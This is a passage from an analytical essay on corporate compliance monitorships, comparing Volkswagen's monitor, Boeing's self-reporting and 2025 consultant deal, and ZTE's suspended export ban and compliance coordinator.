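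If Thompson found a new defeat device (software or hardware that cheats an emissions test), he would normally alert Volkswagen's general counsel, chief compliance officer or audit committee. He was supposed to go directly to prosecutors if the matter threatened public health or involved senior managers. Once he believed misconduct had actually happened, he had to tell prosecutors and let them decide whether to tell Volkswagen.

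He gave his first report as monitor to the management board and prosecutors on 30 March 2018, according to *Independent monitor*, a page in Volkswagen's 2019 annual report. The agreement allowed him to show Volkswagen a draft first. But the civil decree, like Abbott's, required him to send each draft audit to the company and the government at the same time.

Volkswagen had 150 days to adopt every recommendation in the first report. It could object within 60 days to any it considered too burdensome, too expensive, impractical or unlawful, but it had to propose another way of achieving the same aim. Volkswagen and Thompson then had 45 days to agree. If they failed, Volkswagen had to consult prosecutors, and it did not have to carry out the disputed recommendation while prosecutors considered whether it was in breach.

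Thompson's influence therefore came from the chance that prosecutors would side with him. Their main threat was a new prosecution, which would have been out of proportion to a dispute over one policy. They could also extend the agreement by up to a year, which was probably the more credible threat because it would mean more fees and interviews.

Two more rounds followed, with reports on 8 February and 5 November 2019. Volkswagen had 120 days to adopt the recommendations in each. Finally, Thompson had to assess whether the reforms would last and decide whether to certify the program.

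### Why the term grew by 90 days

On 17 October 2019 Volkswagen announced that the Justice Department and Thompson had granted it 90 more days. The company said it needed the time to test its new measures fully and adjust them where necessary, so that Thompson could submit his final report.

The timetable makes this explanation believable. Volkswagen had until early March 2020 to adopt the recommendations in the November report, and Thompson's final report was due 60 days before his term ended. With the original end date in June, he would have had only a month or two to see whether the last changes worked. The extension raised that to four or five months, which is still a short time to test a procedure for approving engine software, because a car takes years to develop.

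The plea agreement allowed prosecutors to extend the term by up to a year if they determined that Volkswagen had failed to meet an obligation. Volkswagen mentioned no such finding and described the extension as a way to help it finish. Either way, the outcome was mild, since the extension lasted only three months.

### Privilege, privacy and withheld documents

The best-documented dispute of the monitorship was about what Thompson could read. In August 2018, he wrote in his first public audit that he had disagreed with some of Volkswagen's claims of attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. The first protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and the second protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Daily Herald's *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal* reports that the company had used privilege to redact documents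 it gave him. DW's *VW auditor* (2018) also mentions objections based on privacy. Thompson added that Volkswagen had promised to provide information more readily and was discussing the problem with him more often.

Volkswagen had an understandable reason to be careful about showing privileged documents to a monitor, because a company that does so risks losing the privilege against everyone else, including investors and customers who are suing it. But one of Volkswagen's in-house lawyers had helped set off the destruction of evidence, so legal files were among the places a monitor would most want to look.

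Neither settlement required Volkswagen to give up its privilege. The company had to try to resolve each dispute to Thompson's satisfaction, consistent with the law. Under the plea agreement, if that failed, he could require Volkswagen to notify him and prosecutors in writing, describing generally what it was withholding and giving the legal basis. Prosecutors could then consider asking for the material again. No judge or other neutral person would review the material and rule on the privilege claim unless prosecutors were willing to pursue the matter as a breach of the agreement.

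The civil decree had a clearer penalty, though a small one. If the government believed Volkswagen was denying the auditor access, it could give notice. After 30 days, the penalty was $1,000 a day for 15 days, $5,000 a day for the next 15, and then $10,000 a day. Refusing for a full year after the notice would have cost about $3.1 million, or roughly 0.2% of the civil penalty Volkswagen had already agreed to pay. Paying would have been cheaper than handing over a document that could have cost the company hundreds of millions in a lawsuit.

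Foreign law raised a similar problem, because most of the relevant people and records were in Germany. The plea agreement made the monitor's access subject to data protection and labor laws, and it made Volkswagen responsible for advising him on them. Volkswagen was therefore a main source of advice on the legal limits of its own supervision. The company had already given prosecutors documents in ways that avoided conflicts with foreign privacy law, and prosecutors had counted this as cooperation.

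The decree is less consistent. Its introduction states that the laws of other countries "shall not affect the Defendants' obligations". But the paragraph on the auditor's access lets Volkswagen seek to withhold material if it reasonably believes that producing it would be "inconsistent with applicable law", and a German company would naturally read that phrase as including German law. A better decree would name the foreign laws in advance and specify how the company must obtain consent, remove names or let the auditor read records on site.

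### What the public audits found

Thompson published his first audit on 27 August 2018. According to *Thompson Report VW Has Work to Do* (2018), from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors to which he belongs, the audit found that Volkswagen had only just begun the steps needed to prevent future scandals. DW reports that he had recently criticized the company for replacing too few people.

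The plea agreement gives some support to that criticism. By January 2017 Volkswagen had dismissed six people over the fraud, suspended eight and disciplined three others. Together they were fewer than half the number who had deleted documents. According to the statement of facts, one of the supervisors who took part in the deception was still in charge of the Volkswagen brand's engine development. A new code of conduct would have had little credibility with engineers who saw the same managers still in place.

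The second audit came out on 4 September 2019 and the third in June 2020. According to Automotive World's *Volkswagen completes final audit under Third Partial Consent Decrees with U.S. authorities*, the third audit found no new violations and concluded that Volkswagen had met its obligations under the decrees. The word "new" suggests that Thompson had found violations earlier. These need not have involved pollution, since the company could also violate the decree by setting up a committee late or missing a reporting deadline.

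### What the certificate covered

On 14 September 2020 Thompson and Volkswagen announced that the company had met its commitments under the plea agreement. The agreement required Thompson to certify whether the compliance program was "reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations" of anti-fraud and environmental laws. Volkswagen's announcement, which Automotive World carried, described a program "that will prevent and detect violations", a much stronger claim than the one Thompson had to certify.

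A reasonable program can still miss a fraud. A monitor who certifies a program confirms that suitable rules exist, that the company has trained people to follow them, and that they worked when the monitor tested them. To certify that nobody was cheating, Thompson would have had to examine the software in every engine the group made, which was far beyond his mandate and probably beyond any monitor's ability.

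There is a reasonable argument for settling for less. The diesel fraud needed many people to keep quiet for years, and a program that separates testers from developers, or gives worried engineers somewhere to report their concerns, makes that silence harder to maintain. It can also work against frauds nobody has thought of yet, while a search for defeat devices can find only those devices. But the engine department's supervisors directed this fraud, and managers like them normally run a company's controls.

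Signed assurances had also failed at Volkswagen before. Its applications to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) included a signed statement that, to the best of its knowledge, its emission controls would not pose an unreasonable risk to public health. The agency relied on what Volkswagen had told it when it issued its approvals. Under the plea agreement, the chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify at the end that the company had reported any evidence or allegation of new emissions violations. The threat of prosecution for a false statement gave that certificate more force, but the certificate covered only what Volkswagen had learned.

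The civil decree contained the closest thing to a check on results. It required Volkswagen to test cars from model years 2017 to 2019 on real roads with portable measuring equipment. Each year, Volkswagen tested a third of its test groups (sets of vehicles that the EPA approves together), using one randomly chosen production car from each. An independent firm tested cars from two more groups, normally those with the highest expected sales, on public roads in the United States, using methods it chose independently of Volkswagen. Volkswagen had to publish the results and could not claim they were confidential.

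One car per group is a reasonable sample because cars of the same type run the same software, so a defeat device in one is probably in all of them. Driving on real roads also makes it harder for the software to recognize a test. The weakness was that a bad result would not automatically have kept a car off the market. Both sides acknowledged in the decree that American law had no standard for using road tests to decide whether a car qualified for approval. High emissions on the road would still have been embarrassing and might have prompted an investigation.

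### Did it work?

In a statement that Volkswagen released with its announcement, Thompson called the company "a better organization today than it was three years ago" and said it would need "continued vigilance". The company had adopted nearly 300 new or revised policies, expanded its whistleblower system, and given its brands and regional offices more freedom to make decisions. Ethisphere's *Volkswagen*, an account of how the company managed the monitorship, presents Thompson's appointment as a critical step in Volkswagen's efforts to change.

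Most of this praise comes from people with an interest in the result. Volkswagen wanted to put the scandal behind it, and Beveridge & Diamond used its announcement to offer similar services to other clients. Thompson had his own reputation to consider, though his public criticism in 2018 makes his later approval more credible. The number of new policies is poor evidence either way, since engineers may ignore them.

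The main reason for doubt is that outsiders cannot check his judgment. His three reports as monitor, the ones that assessed whether senior managers were committed to the program, remain confidential. In August 2018 he thought Volkswagen had only just begun, and 25 months later he certified it. The company may well have changed that much, but the public has to take this largely on trust. Even several clean years would be limited evidence, because Volkswagen sold cars with the cheating software for about six years before admitting it.

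In September 2019, while Thompson was still working, Volkswagen reached a separate settlement with the EPA to avoid exclusion from American public contracts. It accepted a second auditor for a planned three years, a term due to end about two years after Thompson left. Exclusion would have reduced the company's sales without closing any factories, which made it a more practical threat than a shutdown.

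## Boeing: compliance promised without a monitor

In January 2021, the aircraft maker Boeing settled a charge that it had deceived its regulator. Volkswagen had to let an outsider judge its compliance program, but Boeing got no monitor and promised to test its program itself and report the results. Three years later, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. It negotiated a guilty plea that included a monitor, but a judge rejected the plea. In May 2025, the Department accepted a consultant whom Boeing would propose.

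### The deception behind the charge

The 737 MAX is an updated version of Boeing's 737 jet. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down. In 2015, Boeing employees told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group responsible for pilot training requirements that MCAS could activate only in an extreme high-speed turn. Boeing then extended the software to nearly the plane's whole speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing.

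In the statement of facts attached to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admits that two of its technical pilots discovered the change in November 2016 and hid it from that FAA group. One of them twice asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report, and the FAA did. As a result, the manuals did not mention MCAS. Pilots of the older 737 could also qualify for the MAX with a few hours of training on a computer, which saved airlines the cost of simulator sessions and made the plane easier to sell.

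MCAS activated on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two planes died. Regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

### Boeing reports on itself

On 7 January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of that was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. This penalty was at the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines.

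The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* gives prosecutors' reasons for considering a monitor unnecessary. They said that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the expanded software. The company had also begun to improve its compliance program and agreed to report on its progress. Boeing's past record was less reassuring. It included a criminal conviction from 1989, a non-prosecution agreement from 2006 and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality.

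Boeing had 60 days to write a plan for reviewing its compliance program. Prosecutors could comment on the plan and settled any disputes. Boeing then had to inspect documents, interview people, test its controls at sample sites and send prosecutors a report within a year. It had to follow this with two more reviews and reports, and the two sides met at least quarterly. The reports were confidential.

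These steps closely resemble a monitor's, but Boeing carried them all out itself. Self-reporting is cheaper than a monitorship, and a company's own staff know where to look. But prosecutors had no staff in the factories, so they depended on Boeing to choose the right sites and recognize problems.

The families asked for a monitor, which both prosecutors and Boeing opposed. According to Compliance Week, federal judge Reed O'Connor in Texas refused their request in February 2023. He found that the Justice Department had violated the families' rights by negotiating without consulting them, but held that he had no authority to review or change a DPA.

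### What counted as a breach

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The DPA expired two days later, but prosecutors had another six months to evaluate Boeing's compliance, according to a Justice Department letter to the families (2024). On 14 May the prosecutors declared a breach. Boeing responded that it had honored the agreement, according to TRT World's *Boeing faces deadline to rebut US prosecution*.

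Prosecutors set out their reasons in a factual basis attached to the 2025 agreement. Boeing has not admitted to this part, and both sides agreed that it gives the prosecutors' views. It concerns Boeing's promise to run a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, and does not mention the blowout. Prosecutors thought Boeing had never properly extended the program to the factory floor.

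Factory work is linked to fraud through the certificate Boeing must give the FAA before delivering a 737 MAX to an American customer. In it, Boeing certifies that the plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The employee who signs relies on records of how workers built the plane. If those records are false, the certificate may be false too, and Boeing would then have misled the FAA again.

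Boeing requires workers to assemble a plane in a set order. If someone leaves a step unfinished, others have to complete it later, out of sequence, which is harder, makes defects more likely and may mean removing parts already in place. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own safety assessments found that out-of-sequence work could lead the company to deliver an unairworthy plane. According to prosecutors, senior executives still prioritized moving planes through the factories over reducing such work. The compliance department took no part in the assessments, so it never considered whether out-of-sequence work might lead to false statements to the FAA.

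When workers remove a part, they are supposed to create a record. Boeing will not certify the plane until someone has reinstalled and reinspected the part and closed that record. But if nobody creates the record, nothing blocks certification, so this control, like the rules on positive tests at Abbott's plant, works only if a worker takes the first step. Boeing received many reports of workers breaking the removal policy during the DPA, and the FAA had taken many formal or informal actions over it since 2019.

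Mechanics and inspectors also stamp each job to affirm that they completed it properly. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. It responded with training and reminders, but prosecutors said it did too little to check whether these worked. In April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in Charleston, South Carolina. The employees involved had not understood the stamping policy.

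### Would a monitor have noticed?

A monitor could have found much of this in Boeing's files, which already contained the safety assessments and the complaints about stamps. Prosecutors were supposed to meet with Boeing at least four times a year, but they neither declared a breach nor extended the term before it ran out. Boeing disclosed the false stamps in Charleston only after the blowout. It seems likely that the accident made everyone look harder, and that Boeing's reports alone would not have led prosecutors to find a breach.

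But a monitor appointed in 2021 might have examined the wrong part of the company. The crime involved two pilots who misled one office of the FAA, so a monitor's mandate would probably have focused on how Boeing communicated with regulators. Prosecutors acknowledged that Boeing did improve this, with new procedures and mandatory training. PG&E's monitor spent his early years on gas pipelines because the company's conviction concerned gas. A monitor at Boeing could similarly have approved the new procedures while mechanics elsewhere in the company signed off on unfinished work.

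### A guilty plea with a monitor

After finding the breach, prosecutors told Boeing to plead guilty or face trial. Boeing agreed in principle to plead guilty on 7 July 2024, and the parties filed the full plea agreement on 24 July. TRT World's *Boeing agrees to plead guilty to criminal fraud charge* reports that Boeing would pay another $243.6 million, invest at least $455 million in compliance and safety, and accept a monitor for three years. The deal did not give Boeing immunity for the door plug blowout. The monitor would be a condition of probation, according to the Justice Department's filing (2024).

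Prosecutors proposed to choose the monitor in an unusually open way. They would advertise for applicants and select six qualified candidates, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Execs Prioritized Production Over Quality, DOJ Says*. Boeing could strike one of the six, and the government would choose from the rest. The families worried about Boeing's influence over the choice, though companies normally have more influence over who monitors them.

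The monitor would have examined Boeing's compliance with fraud laws and left design and engineering to the FAA. At a hearing in October 2024, Boeing's lawyers argued that a wider mandate would intrude on the FAA's work, according to Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024). One of those lawyers, Mark Filip, had been PG&E's monitor, and his mandate there had grown during his term.

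### Why the judge refused it

O'Connor rejected the plea on 5 December 2024. Under this type of plea agreement, a judge who accepts the plea must impose the sentence the parties negotiated, so he could not keep the conviction and rewrite the monitorship terms. But he had broad discretion to reject the whole deal, which he did not have with the DPA.

In his order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), Judge O'Connor objected partly to the court's small role. The government would choose the monitor and receive the reports, and following the monitor's recommendations would not be a condition of Boeing's probation. If Boeing ignored a recommendation, O'Connor would have had little basis to act. He also objected that Boeing could strike a candidate for monitor. OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024) quotes his view that "marginalizing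 the Court" undermined public confidence in the probation.

O'Connor also objected to a clause requiring the Justice Department to choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity and inclusion. He wanted the choice based solely on competence. The families had opposed the clause too, because it might make race a factor, and had asked for a monitor chosen by the court and reporting to it, according to FreightWaves' *Boeing’s $243M plea deal rejected by federal judge*. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn’t Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* (2024) notes that O'Connor devoted far more of his ruling to diversity than to the court's role, and that law professors thought he had gone further than necessary.

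The objection to the court's role was stronger, because O'Connor would have been responsible for Boeing's probation without the control over its monitor that Judge Alsup had at PG&E. Prosecutors could have responded by giving him more control, but within six months they chose a kind of settlement that did not need his approval.

### The agreement of May 2025

In March 2025 O'Connor issued an order setting the case for trial. On 29 May prosecutors signed an NPA with Boeing and promised to drop the charge. The widely reported figure of $1.1 billion combines three sums:

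1. A criminal penalty of $243.6 million, on top of the same amount that Boeing had paid in 2021. Together the payments equal the maximum fine the law allowed.
2. Another $444.5 million for the victims' families, to be shared equally among the 346 estates, or nearly $1.3 million for each.
3. At least $455 million of spending on compliance, quality and safety. Boeing could count money it had spent since July 2024, but not the consultant's fees.

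Boeing's directors also had to meet the families, with at least 80% of the board attending in person. The company's obligations last for two years from the signing or from the day it retains the consultant, whichever is later. Prosecutors can extend them by up to a year or end them early. Prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing has breached the agreement, and if they find a breach, they can bring back the old charge and use Boeing's admissions against it.

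At the end, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that the program meets the agreement's requirements. At Volkswagen, the monitor had to make a similar judgment. Boeing's consultant has to report on the program but does not have to certify it.

### The consultant compared with a monitor

Attachment D of the agreement describes the independent compliance consultant. The table compares this arrangement with Boeing's self-reporting under the DPA and with Volkswagen's monitor.

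| | Boeing's self-reporting (2021) | Boeing's consultant (2025) | Volkswagen's monitor (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | No outsider | Boeing proposes one person, and prosecutors approve or refuse | Volkswagen proposed three people, and prosecutors picked one |
| Who reviews the program | Boeing | Boeing, while the consultant assists and observes | The monitor |
| Access | Boeing selects the sites and records | No explicit right of access, but the consultant must tell prosecutors if Boeing withholds necessary information without good cause | Documents, facilities and employees within the mandate |
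| Written reports | Three, by Boeing | At least two, by the consultant | Three rounds, by the monitor |
| If the company rejects a recommendation | No outside recommendations | Boeing has the final decision and gives prosecutors its reasons | Volkswagen had to propose another way to achieve the same aim, and consult prosecutors if the monitor disagreed |

The selection rules leave prosecutors little room to insist on a tougher candidate. Prosecutors may consider only whether the candidate knows fraud law, has run or assessed compliance programs for a publicly traded company, and has certified that they have no conflicts of interest. The candidate must have no "ongoing" interest in Boeing, so someone who worked for it in the past could still qualify. Boeing and the consultant may not discuss future employment during the term, and the consultant cannot join Boeing for two years afterwards.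 Unlike Volkswagen's monitor, the consultant does not need a team that knows the industry.

The consultant's reporting duties are closer to a monitor's than the title suggests. A consultant who believes a crime has occurred must tell prosecutors immediately and let them help decide whether Boeing should know. The consultant can also ask to meet prosecutors at any time, including to complain that Boeing has rejected a recommendation. Like Volkswagen's monitor, the consultant cannot enforce recommendations.

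The larger difference is that a monitor decides what to test and then tests it, while Boeing's consultant writes a joint work plan with the company and watches the company test itself. The plan can therefore leave out an uncomfortable subject before the review begins. Prosecutors may comment on the plan within 30 days, but unlike the DPA, the agreement does not expressly let them settle disputes about it. Boeing also keeps its attorney-client privilege.

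The consultant is supposed to address the causes of the 2024 breach but may not substantively review Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing. The consultant could ask whether Boeing audits its stamps, but could not judge whether a mechanic had installed a part correctly. The monitor in the rejected plea deal would also have left design and engineering to the FAA, so replacing the monitor with a consultant only partly explains these limits.

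### The judge's criticism and the appeal

Prosecutors asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. They said a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment. They also cited improvements in Boeing's compliance program and the FAA's commitment to continued close oversight. *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reports that, by the government's count, the families of 110 victims supported settling before trial or did not oppose the deal, while nearly 100 families opposed it. More than a dozen relatives spoke at a hearing in September 2025. Catherine Berthet, whose daughter died in Ethiopia, asked O'Connor not to let Boeing "buy its freedom".

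Judge O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025 but agreed with much of the families' criticism. In his view, the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." He pointed out that the government had first said Boeing needed a monitor because it had failed to reform itself, but now trusted the company to reform with a consultant of its own choosing. He called the argument about the risk of a trial "unserious" because Boeing had already signed a confession to every element of the crime. These passages appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a post by a lawyer for the families.

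O'Connor was probably right that an acquittal was unlikely. The government's argument about money was stronger, because the NPA already imposed the maximum fine and a judge would not have had to order any restitution for the families after a conviction. But a trial could have added a conviction and probation, with a monitor under the court's control. Many of the families cared more about those than about the payment.

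He concluded that he could not refuse a dismissal just because he thought it was against the public interest. The government had not acted in bad faith, had given reasons and had consulted the families. Refusing might also have changed little, because paragraph 22 of the NPA bound prosecutors to their promise not to prosecute Boeing even if he denied their request. The case would have stayed pending with no plan to try it.

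The families appealed, and a panel of the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* on 31 March 2026. The panel held that the challenge to the DPA was moot because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from it. It found that prosecutors had satisfied their duty to confer with the families through a video call in May 2025 and had not misled them about the new agreement. It also held that the victims' rights law gave the panel no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

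One part of the ruling makes the NPA somewhat stronger. The families had argued that the threat of prosecution was empty because it was too late to charge Boeing again. The panel disagreed because the charge was still pending when the parties signed the agreement, which preserved it. The court denied a rehearing and issued an amended opinion on 22 May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. After that, only prosecutors could enforce the agreement.

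### The FAA's oversight of production

The FAA supervised Boeing's factories while the courts considered who should supervise its compliance program. After the blowout, the agency limited how many 737 MAX jets Boeing could build each month and increased its inspections. A production cap is less drastic than grounding the fleet because Boeing can still make and deliver planes. It also addresses the problem prosecutors later described, since executives gain less from rushing unfinished planes down the line if they can't sell more of them. The prospect of a higher limit also gives Boeing a reason to keep improving.

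Like the NRC at Millstone, the FAA could act without a court, because Boeing needs its approval to build and deliver planes. The FAA's fines are a much weaker tool. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing paid the $3.1 million over production and safety violations involving the 737, which is about 1% of the criminal penalty in the NPA.

Prosecutors cited the FAA's closer oversight as a reason for accepting the NPA, but the agreement doesn't bind the FAA or any other agency. The FAA can raise the cap or withdraw inspectors while the agreement is in force, and prosecutors would not automatically get a monitor if it did. The FAA's history with Boeing is another reason for caution, because Boeing employees deceived the agency about MCAS, and workers kept breaking the policy on removal records despite the agency's repeated actions.

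### The consultant's status in 2026

More than a year after the agreement was signed, it is unclear whether Boeing has retained a consultant, or whom. The Justice Department's history of the case, updated on 24 July 2026, includes neither the consultant's name nor a retention date. The agreement sets no deadline for Boeing to propose someone. However, Boeing told investors that the two-year term starts when it retains the consultant, so delay would only prolong its obligations.

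Unless prosecutors end the agreement early, Boeing's obligations will last until at least 29 May 2027, and longer if hiring the consultant took months. The consultant's first report is due within a year of the hiring, so prosecutors may already have it. The reports are confidential unless prosecutors disclose them. The Department reassigned such work in October 2026, so the officials who read the final report may not be the ones who negotiated the deal.

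## ZTE: an export ban suspended on condition of monitoring

Prosecutors can revive an old charge if Boeing breaks its 2025 agreement, whereas ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, risked losing the American chips and software its products needed. In 2017 the US Commerce Department banned exports to ZTE but suspended the ban on condition that the company obey export law and submit to audits. A year later ZTE admitted lying about disciplining its staff, and Commerce activated the ban. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. After President Trump intervened, it regained its supplies that summer under a much tougher settlement.

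### The guilty plea and the judge's monitor

Between January 2010 and March 2016 ZTE shipped $32 million of American cellular network equipment to Iran and made 283 shipments of phones to North Korea, according to TRT World's *US fines China's ZTE $1.2B for violating Iran, DPRK sanctions*. The company knew this was illegal. In 2011 its chief executive approved a legal department memo on how to evade American export controls. In early 2016, during an investigation, ZTE set up a team of employees to destroy or alter records of its Iranian business before its outside lawyers and forensic accountants could see them. Each team member faced a penalty of about $150,000 for talking about the work.

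In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty in federal court in Texas to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and lying to federal agents. It paid $892 million in criminal and civil penalties and accepted three years' probation with a monitor.

Judge Ed Kinkeade wanted more control over ZTE's monitor than the parties had offered him. *ZTE Update* (Monahan, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) reports that he rejected the person ZTE and prosecutors had agreed on and chose James Stanton, a former Texas state judge. The court would write Stanton's work plan, receive his reports and settle any disputes. Volkswagen's monitor, by contrast, wrote his own plan, and prosecutors reviewed it and settled disputes. ZTE and the prosecutors presumably accepted Kinkeade's changes to save the deal. Judge O'Connor, who sat in the same district, later rejected Boeing's plea agreement partly because it gave him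 no such role.

### False letters about 39 employees

Commerce reached its own settlement with ZTE at the same time. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, imposed a seven-year denial order and immediately suspended it, along with $300 million of the civil penalty. A denial order bans a company from receiving or dealing in American goods, software and technology covered by the export rules, and bans everyone else from supplying the company with them. ZTE had to tell the truth, commit no further violations and submit six audits. If ZTE broke these conditions, BIS could activate the ban and collect the $300 million.

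ZTE had already broken its word by then. In a November 2016 letter, it told the government that it had disciplined or would soon discipline 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. In a second letter, in July 2017, it said it had carried out the measures against nine named employees. On 2 February 2018, BIS asked ZTE for the current position, pay and bonuses of everyone covered by the two letters.

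According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE did not issue the promised letters of reprimand until about a month after BIS asked about them, and it had paid all but one of the employees concerned their 2016 bonuses. Some of the 39 employees on the list had left the company years earlier, so the list overstated how many ZTE could still discipline.

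ZTE admitted the false statements by telephone on 6 March, and a week later BIS gave notice that it might activate the ban. In its reply, ZTE asked why it would risk a penalty that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait for an internal investigation to answer that question. BIS refused because no explanation could make the statements true. It also pointed out that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the case. BIS doubted that another $300 million in penalties would make the company honest, since $892 million had not.

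ZTE's question is still worth asking, since the threat of ruin did not prevent the lie. Managers most likely did not expect anyone to check payroll records, and a severe penalty does little to deter people who think nobody will find out. The managers may also have cared more about protecting colleagues than about a remote danger to the company.

It is unclear whether BIS or the monitor caught ZTE. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) attributed the company's admission to BIS's request for documents when it announced the ban. Kinkeade later wrote that Stanton's team had caught the company. Both could be true if the monitor's work prompted the request, but the BIS order does not mention him.

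### Why the ban worked so quickly

BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018, ten weeks after its request, with immediate effect. According to the law firm Wiley's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), ZTE could not buy even common, off-the-shelf American components or commercial software, let alone advanced chips. Nobody could service or repair American equipment that ZTE already owned, so a stockpile would have helped only temporarily.

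The loss of chips, software and components forced ZTE to halt major operations, according to *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US*, a Reuters story in The Standard. No agency had ordered it to close a factory. ZTE announced the halt in early May, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

The threat was credible mainly because Commerce could carry it out alone. BIS had to give notice and consider ZTE's reply, but it did not need a judge, and American companies had to obey the order whatever ZTE did. Americans also had less to lose than with Abbott or PG&E. The ban hurt ZTE's American suppliers and foreign networks that used its equipment, but did not cut American households off from anything essential.

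This power depends on ZTE's need for US chips, and that need may not last. If ZTE could buy equivalent chips elsewhere, a denial order would harm it much less. Export law also covers advanced AI chips, so it is one possible way to supervise a compute operator.

### How the president changed the price of breach

In May 2018 Trump announced that he had instructed Commerce to help get ZTE "back into business", according to International Trade Insights' *Commerce Strikes Deal with Chinese Telecom Company ZTE with Largest Fine* (2018). He was negotiating a trade deal with China at the time. Commerce announced a new settlement on 7 June. Some members of Congress thought it too lenient and planned to restore sanctions. The Washington Times (2018) reports that Trump reached a deal with lawmakers in July to drop the plan. ZTE resumed business that month.

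Before the president intervened, the penalty for ZTE's breach was seven years without American technology, which the company did not expect to survive. The intervention reduced the penalty to about three months of lost business, $1.4 billion in payments and deposits, and new management. This was still a heavy punishment for lying about bonuses, but ZTE and similar companies had learned that governments could bargain over a ban and that a president could overrule the officials who imposed it.

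The severity of the ban probably made this more likely. Destroying China's second-largest telecommunications equipment maker was bound to become a diplomatic matter, and BIS had few milder options. It could collect $300 million, which it considered useless, or shorten the ban. But ZTE is unlikely to have agreed to replace its whole board if the ban had not already stopped its operations.

### The settlement of June 2018

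The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* replaced the 2017 settlement with Commerce. ZTE's guilty plea and its probation remained in force.

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to Commerce | $361 million | Another $1 billion, within 60 days |
| Money at risk | $300 million, due on breach | $400 million, already in escrow |
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
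| Probationary period | Seven years | Ten years |
| Commerce's own overseer | None | A special compliance coordinator |
| Audits | Six | Nine |
| Leadership | ZTE promised to discipline those involved | New boards, and dismissal of all senior leaders |

ZTE had to put the $400 million in an American bank that BIS approved. If ZTE breaches the agreement, BIS can take all or part of the money, and the bank must pay on receiving the order. BIS can therefore fit the penalty to a smaller violation without halting the company's operations. If ZTE complies for ten years, it gets the money back.

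ZTE had 30 days to replace the boards of both companies that signed and to dismiss everyone at or above senior vice-president. It also had to dismiss any executive responsible for the original violations or the false letters, and it could not rehire any of these people. BIS could grant exemptions.

BIS chooses the coordinator, ZTE pays him, and only BIS can remove him. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, in August, after the 30 days allowed by the agreement had passed. The parties expected him to need at least six staff. He reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, every quarter in the first year and then at least twice a year. If ZTE objects to something he does and they cannot agree, BIS decides. ZTE may not hire him or his staff until five years after the order ends. These terms make him far more independent of ZTE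 than the consultant whom Boeing could propose in 2025 would be of Boeing.

ZTE also has to give the coordinator regular reports on its compliance spending, certified by its chief financial officer. A sudden cut could alert him to trouble before any illegal shipment took place.

**Access in China.** The agreement requires ZTE to keep its export records in the United States or make them fully accessible from there. American officials can check where ZTE's shipments end up, including in China, and for transactions after 2 March 2017 these checks do not have to follow the usual understanding between the two governments. If ZTE withholds a document from BIS as a Chinese state secret, it must describe the document and confirm that it has asked Beijing to release the document. The agreement's terms on state secrets are clearer than those on German law in Volkswagen's decree, but they provide no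 solution if Beijing refuses.

The agreement's wording on attorney-client privilege is confused. Nothing in the agreement is supposed to compel ZTE to waive the privilege, but in the next sentence ZTE promises not to assert it over any compliance material that the coordinator seeks. This could easily lead to a dispute like the one at Volkswagen, though at ZTE the agency that wants the material would also decide the dispute between the coordinator and the company.

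If ZTE breaks any condition, BIS can activate a new ten-year ban, starting on the date it finds the breach. A violation in the final month could therefore lead to as long a ban as one in the first. ZTE gave up any right to appeal the activation within the agency, and any buyer of the business must accept the same obligations.

### Two overseers in parallel

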